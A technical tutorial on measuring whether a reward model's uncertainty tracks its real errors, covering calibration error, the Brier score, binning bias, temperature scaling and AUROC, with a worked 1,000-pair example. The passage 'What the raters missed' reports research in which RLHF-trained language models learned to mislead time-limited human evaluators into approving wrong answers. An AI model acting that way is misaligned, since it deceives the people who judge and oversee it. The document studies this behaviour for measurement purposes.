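# How to measure whether a reward model's uncertainty tracks its true error

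## Reward models, their uncertainty and their errors

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models in place of human raters, whose judgments are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer produced in training. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its answers score highly. A simpler method, best-of-n, is to draw n answers and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods favor answers with high scores, including those the reward model has scored too high by mistake.

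Some reward models therefore also output an uncertainty score, which is meant to be high where the model's judgment is likely to be wrong. Researchers can test whether it is, but the result depends on how they define an error and whose labels they trust.

### From two scores to a probability

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that a rater picked and the answer that the rater passed over. Neither answer carries an absolute grade. The reward model gives both a score, and the difference between the two scores is the margin. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the margin into a preference probability, the probability that one answer is better than the other:

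$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\text{margin})}$$

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1.10 gives 0.75 and a margin of 2.94 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's pick. The loss on a pair is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Over many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when p equals the share of raters who make that pick, so p is a forecast of what raters will choose.

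The shape of the curve depends on an assumption about those raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the rater picks the answer with the larger sum. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers has a standard logistic distribution. With a standard normal distribution instead, a margin of 1 would mean a probability of 0.84 rather than 0.73. Real raters may fit neither curve, which is one reason to check the probabilities against data.

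### Two families of uncertainty score

The uncertainty score that takes the least compute is one minus the model's confidence in a judgment. Confidence is the preference probability of the answer that the model ranks higher, so it never falls below 0.5, and the uncertainty score is largest when p is close to 0.5. Computing the score requires only p from a single reward model.

The alternative is to measure how much the prediction varies among reward models that fit the training data about equally well. This is usually done with an ensemble of several reward models for the same task, using the standard deviation of their predictions, called the ensemble spread, as the uncertainty score. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pre-trained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained it on data in which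 each comparison was randomly either counted twice or left out. Many full-sized copies require a lot of compute, and *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods, lists versions that need less, such as small separate "heads" on top of one shared network.

A Bayesian posterior gives a similar estimate of uncertainty from a single model. It is a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer, given the training data. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of an answer with features z is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where the matrix H adds up the feature differences between the two answers in each training pair. The uncertainty is large when the answer has features that hardly differed within those pairs.

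The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. Two ensemble members can therefore agree on every pair while their raw scores differ by a constant, and the spread of those scores will overstate their disagreement. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero for this reason. Gleave and Irving measured the spread of the probabilities, where the constant cancels.

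The two families can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. For example, four reward models might all give 0.52 on pair A, but give 0.99, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.56 on pair B, which averages 0.80. Pair A is more uncertain when measured by closeness to 0.5, but pair B is more uncertain when measured by spread, because its standard deviation is about 0.2 and pair A's is zero.

The standard names for what lies behind this are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the labels, as when raters disagree, and more data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, and more data would. If Y is 1 when the rater picks the first answer and 0 otherwise, and θ runs over the ensemble members, the variance of Y splits exactly:

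$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta] + \mathrm{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]$$

Uncertainty from disagreement between members is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric. For pair B, the total of 0.16 splits into 0.03 epistemic and 0.13 aleatoric. For pair A, all 0.25 is aleatoric.

The arithmetic is sound, but the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less reliable. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which deals with reward models that score single steps of a solution, labels the single-model score aleatoric and the ensemble score epistemic. But a single model's p can be near 0.5 either because raters split evenly or because the model has learned nothing about such answers. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that whether ensemble disagreement counts as epistemic depends on what will be deployed. Someone who plans to deploy one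 member doesn't know which to choose, so the disagreement is epistemic. If they deploy the average of all members instead, they have no choice left to make, and the same disagreement becomes part of the average's own entropy.

An ensemble's spread also misses errors that all its members share. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble that predicts how a robot moves, with five heads on one shared network, and finds that the members share 89% of their parameters. An error in the shared part affects all five predictions, so their spread doesn't reveal it. Reward models with heads on a shared network have the same structure. Gleave and Irving fully retrained each member of their ensemble, but started them all from one pre-trained model. They suspect this is why the spread tracked error only weakly.

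One way to test an uncertainty score is to induce each cause of uncertainty in turn and check whether the score rises. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Its uncertainty score is the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. As the researchers flipped more of the training labels, uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong. It was also 48 to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. Both results are in the right direction, but they are averages over whole datasets, so a score could pass both checks without being any higher on the particular pairs that the model gets wrong. Uncertainty can also be low when the model is wrong. Once most labels were flipped, it fell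 again because the labels were consistent and the model had learned the reversed preferences well.

### Three meanings of "error"

The simplest error a reward model can make is to rank the truly worse of two answers higher. The error rate is the share of test pairs on which this happens. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model used to pick good answers only has to get their order right, since any order-preserving transformation of the true reward leaves the same answer on top.

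A reward model can rank responses correctly and still assign the wrong preference probabilities. Doubling every difference in reward between two responses changes none of the model's rankings, but it raises a preference probability of 0.75 to 0.90. If 0.75 was correct, the model is now overconfident.

The size of the margin can be wrong too. The gold reward, a more trusted score, gives a gold margin for the same pair, and the gold-reward gap is the difference between the two margins on a common scale. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses the fact that a bound on the error in scores also bounds the error in probability. The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so a margin that is off by 0.4 changes p by at most 0.1. However, a small error in probability can accompany a large error in the margin. Margins of 3 and 6 give probabilities of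 0.953 and 0.998, which few test sets could tell apart, but a policy trained on the raw scores receives three extra points from the larger margin.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a reward model's margins can shrink substantially while its ordering of answers changes little. Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after randomly swapping a share of the labels. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on pairs, which depends only on the order of the answers, fell by just 0.9 percentage points. The average margin had halved once 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller of two models, and 33% for the larger.

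### Where the ground truth comes from

Finding wrong judgments requires one trustworthy label per pair, the ground truth. Finding wrong probabilities requires frequencies, which can come from counting how often the model's judgment is correct across many pairs of similar confidence, or from collecting several labels on the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the second method on four public datasets in which several people annotated each comparison, taking the share who picked an answer as a "soft label". A soft label measures how divided the raters are, not necessarily how likely an answer is to be better. If one program passes its tests and the other fails, the correct program is better with probability 1, however many raters preferred the other. Finding wrong margins requires a gold score for both answers.

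Experts with enough time can supply better order labels than ordinary raters do. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, relabelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and found that crowdworkers had underestimated the rate of factual errors and of answers that misrepresent the request. Crowdworkers missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. (The three are careful to add that their own labels are not strictly unbiased either.)

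Other tasks, such as maths problems, have an answer key. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that a reward model scored an incorrect solution above the reference solution in 136 of 4,919 cases. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reports a worse result on GSM8K, another set of maths problems, where the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped substantially. The study then kept only pairs in which the right answer scored higher by at least 2. That filter may suit the study's purpose, but it is unsuitable for testing uncertainty because it removes every pair the reward model misjudged, leaving no errors for the uncertainty score to detect.

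When no expert or answer key is available, a second reward model, called the gold model, can stand in for true quality. Wu used the model trained on unswapped labels. Sun, Cheng and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained the gold model on the half not used for the tested model. To get true probabilities, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" on all the human data and drew new labels from its predictions, which gave them the exact probability of each new label. A gold model can score any number of answers with little effort and is the most practical source of gold margins. But all three gold models were trained on the same kind of labels as the tested model, so they will share many of its mistakes.

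### What the raters missed

The most common test of a reward model is how often it agrees with raters' labels that were held out of training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the oracle reward (what one truly wants, such as a correct answer), the human reward (what people with limited time approve of) and the training reward, which imitates the human reward and inherits its weaknesses. Held-out labels sample the human reward, so they can reveal where the reward model departs from the raters' judgments but not where those judgments are wrong.

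Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, and raters pick the wrong one 70% of the time. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the wrong answer a preference probability of 0.70 on every pair. It will agree with about 70 of 100 fresh labels from the same raters, which matches its stated confidence, even though it scores the wrong answer higher on all 100 pairs. Adding more raters of the same kind and taking a majority vote would make the test more misleading, because the measured accuracy would rise towards 100%.

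*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues measured how often people with limited time err. They gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and took the gold labels from people without a time limit. The evaluators were wrong in 41 to 43% of cases before the language model was trained with RLHF and in 48 to 58% afterwards, so they erred more often on the kind of answers that a reward model has to score during training. Asking raters to check their own labels may not help much. When Wu showed 50 people answers they had rejected, under a heading that called them their choice, they let 91% of 200 such swaps pass.

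### An example with 1,000 pairs

A hypothetical test set helps show how the metrics differ. A reward model has judged 1,000 pairs of answers, and a reliable label, such as one from experts or an answer key, identifies the better answer in each pair. The pairs fall into five groups of 200, ordered by the model's confidence.

| Confidence | Margin | Uncertainty score (1 − confidence) | True accuracy | Right judgments | Wrong judgments |
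|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 140 | 60 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 |
| All pairs | | | 0.68 | 680 | 320 |

The error rate is 320/1,000, or 0.32. Accuracy rises with confidence at every step, so the uncertainty score gives some information about where the mistakes are. But accuracy rises more slowly than confidence, and one judgment in five is wrong even in the most confident group.

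The expected calibration error (ECE) is the absolute difference between confidence and true accuracy in each row, averaged over the pairs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random one of the 320 wrong judgments has a higher uncertainty score than a random one of the 680 right ones, with ties counting half. A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the remaining pairs as one withholds rows from the top of the table, where confidence is lowest. Rank correlation with the gold-reward gap measures whether pairs with higher uncertainty also have margins that are further off. Computing it requires an added column of gold margins, because the table records how many judgments were wrong but not by how much.

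## Calibration error for preference probabilities

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the pairs on which its confidence is 0.75, it should rank the better answer higher three times out of four, and the same should hold at every other level c:

$$P(\text{judgment is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of c, because few pairs share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the pairs into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare two averages in each bin. The ECE is the mean of the differences, weighted by the number of pairs $n_m$ in each bin:

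$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the differences are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The five groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of these differences, 0.07. Confidence is never below accuracy in any row, so the ECE also equals the difference between the average confidence (0.75) and the overall accuracy (0.68).

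Because ECE compares averages, errors inside a bin can cancel. The bin with confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.70 might contain 100 chat pairs, where the model is right 85% of the time, and 100 maths pairs, where it is right 55% of the time. The bin would still contribute a difference of only 0.05.

### Two ways to reach an ECE of zero

Replacing each confidence in the table with the true accuracy of its group changes the five values to 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the ECE falls to 0. But the model still makes the same 320 wrong judgments, and the pairs stay in the same order from least to most confident, so any metric that depends only on this order, such as AUROC or the risk–coverage curve, does not change.

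A model can also get an ECE of zero by assigning a confidence of 0.68, its overall accuracy, to every judgment, but that confidence doesn't indicate which judgments are wrong. ECE therefore can't establish that a model is least sure where it is wrong. In practice, Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated even though its spread tracked error only weakly.

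The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. If a judgment with confidence c is right with probability a, its expected score is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term on the right is the miscalibration. The second would remain even if the confidence were perfect, and it is smallest when a is close to 0 or 1. Averaging both terms over the table gives the following.

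| Confidence used | ECE | Miscalibration | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.07 | 0.0075 | 0.2090 | 0.2165 |
| Replaced by true accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.2090 | 0.2090 |
| 0.68 on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.2176 |

Lower scores are better. Separating the pairs into five groups lowers the score by 0.0086, the difference between the last two rows. The model's overconfidence adds back 0.0075, so its score is only 0.0011 better than the constant's.

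The model does worse than the constant on log loss, the quantity that reward models minimize in training. Its average loss is 0.644, against 0.627 for the constant and 0.607 after recalibration. The 40 wrong judgments at a confidence of 0.95 cause this, because each has a loss of 3.0. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability minimizes the expected score. But they penalize large mistakes differently, so they can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better.

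### Listing the better answer first

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a chosen answer followed by a rejected one. If you keep that order and run a standard ECE program on the probability that the first answer is better, every outcome is 1. The observed frequency is then 1 in every bin, whatever the model predicts, so the program returns one minus the average preference probability, which is not a valid measure of calibration.

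For the example model, this faulty calculation gives 0.384. The recalibrated version, which has no calibration error, gets a worse result of 0.418. Multiplying every margin by a huge number would improve the result to 0.32, the error rate, so extreme overconfidence scores better on the faulty metric than perfect calibration does.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores its comparisons in this one-sided way, with the preferred item always second and every label equal to 1. Its reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequency against predicted probability, therefore cover only half of the range. This is not a problem if the horizontal axis shows confidence and the vertical axis shows the share of correct judgments. If the horizontal axis showed the raw preference probability, the plot would be a flat line at 1.

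Scoring by confidence, as in the formula above, avoids the problem. So does entering each pair in both orders with opposite labels, as *RewardUQ* does. Both methods give an ECE of 0.07 for the example if the bins are symmetric around 0.5. When each pair is entered in both orders, an overconfident model's curve lies below the diagonal on the right half of the diagram and above it on the left. The extra entries add no evidence, so error bars for 1,000 pairs would be too narrow if they were computed as if there were 2,000 observations.

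The Brier score and the log loss don't depend on the order of the two answers. Swapping the answers changes p to 1 − p and flips the label, which leaves the loss on the pair unchanged.

### Calibration of upper and lower bounds

Some reward models attach an interval to each answer's score. *RewardUQ* builds it by adding and subtracting a multiple of the answer's uncertainty. The lower bound on the probability that answer y beats answer y′ then combines the lowest plausible score for y with the highest plausible score for y′:

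$$\underline{p}(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(y) - \overline{r}(y')\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the first section, $\underline{r}$ is the lower end of an answer's interval, and $\overline{r}$ is the upper end. Swapping the two ends gives the upper bound on the probability.

A bound should not be equal to the observed frequency. It should only lie on the correct side of it. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) therefore counts lower bounds only where they are too high:

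$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\left(\underline{p}_m - \text{frequency}_m,\; 0\right)$$

The bins now group entries with similar lower bounds, $\underline{p}_m$ is the average lower bound in a bin, and the frequency is the share of entries in which the first answer is better. If every pair appears in both orders, the same formula also covers upper bounds, because the upper bound for y over y′ is one minus the lower bound for y′ over y.

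Suppose the intervals in the example extend 1 above and below each margin. In the most confident group, the margin of 2.94 becomes 1.94 at the lower end, which gives a lower bound of 0.87 on the probability. The true accuracy is 0.80, so the bound is too high by about 0.07. In all the other groups, the bounds are on the correct side of the true accuracy. The faulty bounds make up 200 of the 2,000 entries, so the EBCE is about 0.007.

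That number is small even though the intervals exclude the true accuracy for a fifth of the pairs. It is in the range that *RewardUQ* measured, with an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 for the methods it compared. If the intervals were wide enough to move each margin by 2, the EBCE would be 0. Useless intervals that always run from 0 to 1 would also have an EBCE of 0, so an EBCE means little without the width of the intervals.

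### A share of votes or a chance of being right

So far the example has used reliable labels, but a reward model learns to predict raters' choices. Whether p is calibrated depends on whether one compares it with a single rater's vote, the majority vote or the truth.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A in each of 100 pairs, and A is truly better in 90 of them. The table shows the calibration error of three possible reports.

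| Reported probability for A | Against one rater's vote (0.70) | Against the majority label (1.00) | Against the truth (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each report is perfectly calibrated to one target and miscalibrated to the other two.

Measuring calibration against the majority label can penalize a model for representing human disagreement correctly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a classifier that reproduces the distribution of human judgments exactly. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its measured accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree. The standard calculation reports this gap as a large calibration error. To reduce it, the model would have to overstate how much people agree.

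Recalibrating to majority labels can do active harm for the same reason. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrate this with artificial data in three clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then adjusted its confidence on held-out majority labels. The ECE against the majority fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. (They call the second quantity "true-label" ECE. "True" there refers to the annotators' distribution, not to a correct answer.)

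The adjustment they propose worked as well when fitted to one randomly chosen annotation per example, with no majority vote, as when fitted to the full distribution. This matters for preference data because many datasets have only one vote per pair, which is already the right kind of label for calibrating to vote shares.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, studied how vote shares relate to the truth on 39 datasets with human labels, covering tasks such as image annotation, sentiment and toxicity. When they used the vote share as the confidence, it was generally too low, and the average ECE was 11.98%. The vote share can be too low because the majority can be right more often than each rater. If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, about 70% of the votes will be correct, but the majority will be right 92% of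 the time. Singer and colleagues prove that with a very large crowd, vote shares are calibrated only if nearly every vote is correct.

That argument relies on raters making independent errors. If they share a weakness, as in the earlier example of confident wrong answers, the vote share can be far above the chance of being right. Vote shares are unlikely to err in the same direction across all preference data, so no fixed formula turns them into probabilities of correctness. Even if the ground-truth labels contain no mistakes, a model that has learned the votes well may look underconfident on programs that most raters judged correctly and overconfident on persuasive false answers.

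### How small bins inflate the error

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a measured ECE above 0. In a bin where both confidence and true accuracy are 0.75, the share of right judgments in a sample will rarely be exactly 0.75. Some samples will come out higher and others lower, but the absolute value makes every deviation positive. For a bin of n pairs with true accuracy a, the expected difference is roughly

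$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The bias is 0.024 for 200 pairs and 0.077 for 20. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias may differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons of them.

Small bins make a well-calibrated model look more like a poorly calibrated one. If the stated confidences in the example were all exactly right, the test would still give an average ECE of about 0.022 with five bins of 200 pairs. With 50 bins of 20 pairs, the average would be about 0.07, as high as the overconfident model's real ECE. Noise has less effect on the overconfident model, raising its expected ECE with five bins from 0.07 to about 0.076, because a true difference of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy seldom changes sign by chance.

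Using very few bins can also distort the estimate, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the estimation bias and the number of bins that minimizes those bounds. The analysis covers the two usual types of bins. Equal-width bins divide the range of confidence into equal intervals, some of which may hold very few pairs, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of pairs.

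Equal-mass bins appear to be the safer choice. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) drew simulated test sets from calibration curves fitted to image classifiers, so the true error was known. Equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators compared. With equal-mass bins, the one that chooses the number of bins from the data had an average bias about 30% smaller than that of an estimator that subtracts the expected noise.

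One can estimate the bias that noise adds to a bin's calibration error and subtract it. Suppose a bin holds 20 pairs with confidence 0.75, and the model is right on 16 of them. The observed accuracy is 0.80, which differs from the confidence by 0.05. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats the accuracy as a normal variable with mean 0.80 and variance 0.80 × 0.20/20. The average distance of this variable from 0.75, computed as an integral, is 0.082. This exceeds the observed difference by 0.032, which is the estimated bias. Subtracting it from 0.05 gives a corrected error of 0.018. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* introduced this correction, using random draws instead of the integral, and describes it as a heuristic. The corrected error can be negative when the observed difference is close to 0.

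The correction is simpler for squared differences, because sampling noise adds exactly a(1 − a)/n on average, where n is the number of pairs in the bin. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses this squared version of the metric, corrects for noise with a divisor of n − 1, and provides a confidence interval. Kernel estimators avoid bins by estimating the accuracy at a given confidence from all pairs, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The user still has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, which involves much the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins.

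### Recalibrating on a separate set of pairs

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated reward model's probabilities without retraining it. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by a constant T. Developers choose T to minimize log loss on labelled pairs. A value above 1 lowers confidence, and a value below 1 raises it.

Fitting T to the example table gives a value of about 1.8. The five confidences become 0.53, 0.59, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.84, which lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.2165 to 0.2101. A single constant can't remove all the error. The first four groups are now slightly underconfident, and the last is still overconfident by 0.04.

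Singer and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because a single parameter is hard to overfit on a small dataset, and because it preserves the order of the options. A reward model's judgments, and their ranking by confidence, therefore don't change. Temperature scaling can improve the calibration of the model's probabilities, but it can't make them better at separating correct judgments from mistakes.

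The pairs used to choose T should not also serve as the test set, because the measured calibration error will tend to be too low. This problem is worse with more flexible methods. For example, replacing each bin's confidence with its observed accuracy gives an ECE of exactly 0 on the same pairs, however noisy those accuracies are. If the replacement values come from a separate set with 200 pairs per bin, each will typically be off by about 0.03, and the ECE on the test pairs will reflect that error.

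The separate set should also record how annotators' votes were split, because a temperature fitted to majority labels can leave the model overconfident. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence when it should have been lowered. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human labels each, the best temperature for one network was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution. Even with suitable labels, temperature scaling may reduce the error only slightly. Across the 39 datasets that Singer and colleagues examined, temperature scaling of the vote shares reduced the average ECE only from 11.98% to 10.64%. The average fell to 8.48% when they first mixed the vote shares with the output of Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and tends to be overconfident.

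### What researchers have measured

A temperature fitted on one kind of data may also be wrong for another. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how calibration changes with the data. It tested one small reward model on pairs of English summaries, then on the same pairs with the prompts, the answers or both translated into French, Spanish and German.

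| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

With translated prompts, the model became less accurate but better calibrated. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence must have fallen from about 87% to 81%, more than its accuracy did. With translated answers, accuracy dropped by almost 7 points while confidence hardly changed.

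LeVine and colleagues then randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words to control how far the text departed from the training data. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the ECE rose. With many changes, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and the ECE became lower than on the original text. They acknowledge that the original labels may no longer apply to such damaged text. Even with correct labels, a low ECE here would be weak evidence that the model's confidence is informative. A model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated, but that confidence, like the constant 0.68, does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

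A more recent study covers many reward models at once. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four answers, one of them correct. (They left out its "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct.) They turned the four scores into probabilities that each answer is the best:

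$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is best}) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(s_j)}$$

The paper's formula uses positive utilities, which for a Bradley–Terry model are the exponentials of its scores $s_i$. With two answers instead of four, the formula reduces to the preference probability. The researchers then pooled all four probabilities for every prompt into ten equal-width bins and calculated what they call the top-1 ECE.

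Models with a low top-1 ECE also tended to have high accuracy. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and "Focus" (which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers) and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in safety and Focus, so confidence can follow quality. In mathematics, one small error makes an otherwise good answer wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

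Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If a model is overconfident throughout, its two-answer ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so among equally confident models the more accurate ones automatically have a lower ECE. Top-1 ECE is also not comparable with the 0.07 in the example, because three quarters of the pooled outcomes there are negative, so a model that assigned 0.25 to every answer would have an error of 0. Thies and colleagues prove that neither calibration on pairs nor calibration on the top choice implies the other. For longer rankings, they recommend starting with pairs and regard a pairwise ECE above about 0.1 as a clear sign of a problem.

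Another approach is to change what the reward model outputs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each answer a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The probability that one answer is preferred to another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. A second version also learns from labels that mark answers as bad (ratings 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9).

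On the original RewardBench, the ECE was 26.72% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.62% for the ordinal model and 5.18% for the version with quality labels. The researchers computed the ECE after grouping the ratings into the three quality levels, so it describes the level assigned to an answer, not the preference probability for a pair. The version with quality labels had an advantage because it had trained on these same levels.

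The accuracies reported beside these figures were 69.56%, 81.04% and 90.90%. If all three models were overconfident in every bin, each one's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or 96.3%, 91.7% and 96.1%. The best-calibrated model would then be about as confident as the untrained one, and its ECE would be lower almost entirely because it was right more often. On pairs, the benchmark's usual task, the two trained versions rank in the opposite order. The one with quality labels chose the better answer 88.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the one without.

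## AUROC for detecting wrong judgments

A calibration test checks whether a reward model's confidence works as a probability. Uncertainty scores don't have to be probabilities to show whether the model is least sure where it is wrong. The tester can treat them as a detector of mistakes by using the ground truth to mark each judgment right or wrong, then checking whether the wrong ones tend to have higher uncertainty scores.

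AUROC, the chance that a random wrong judgment is more uncertain than a random right one, puts the result in one number. With W wrong judgments, R right ones and an uncertainty score u, it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{W R}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{right}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{u_i>u_j\}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i=u_j\}\right]$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition after it holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect detector gets an AUROC of 1, and a random score gets 0.5 on average. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer, writes the formula in terms of confidence, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If uncertainty is one minus confidence, the two versions give the same number.

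### Building the curve from the example

Suppose a developer flags every pair whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. As the developer lowers the threshold, they flag the rows of the example table one at a time, starting with the most uncertain.

| Confidence of flagged pairs | Wrong judgments flagged | Right judgments flagged | Share of all wrong | Share of all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
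| None flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 90 | 110 | 0.281 | 0.162 |
| 0.55–0.65 | 170 | 230 | 0.531 | 0.338 |
| 0.55–0.75 | 230 | 370 | 0.719 | 0.544 |
| 0.55–0.85 | 280 | 520 | 0.875 | 0.765 |
| All flagged | 320 | 680 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the share of wrong judgments flagged (vertical axis) against the share of right judgments flagged (horizontal axis), with straight lines between the points. A useless score would flag both at the same rate, so its curve would follow the diagonal. The example's curve runs above the diagonal, by at most 0.19, and the area under the curve is 0.62.

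Comparing pairs of judgments gives the same area. Matching each of the 320 wrong judgments with each of the 680 right ones makes 217,600 pairs. The wrong judgment is more uncertain in 113,900 of them, and 41,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 134,800/217,600, or 0.619. The result would be 0.52 if ties counted for nothing and 0.72 if they counted in full, so a program that breaks ties by the order of the data file could report almost any value in between. Raw margins seldom tie, but ties are common when a language model states its confidence in round numbers.

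### Two AUROCs that are easy to confuse

Standard software can also compute an AUROC for the preference label. The score is then the probability that the first answer is better, and the positive cases are the pairs in which it is. This AUROC mostly reflects how well the model ranks answers. In the example, it is 0.73 when each pair is entered in both orders, compared with 0.62 for error detection.

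The gap is clearer for the earlier model with a constant confidence of 0.68. Its preference-label AUROC is 0.68, because it usually favors the better answer, but its error-detection AUROC is 0.5. A paper that reports "AUROC" for a reward model should therefore state which outcome counts as positive.

Error-detection AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so temperature scaling leaves it at 0.62. One minus confidence, the entropy of the preference probability, p(1 − p) and the negative of the margin's absolute size all give the same AUROC, because with two answers they put the pairs in the same order.

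### Margin is the baseline to beat

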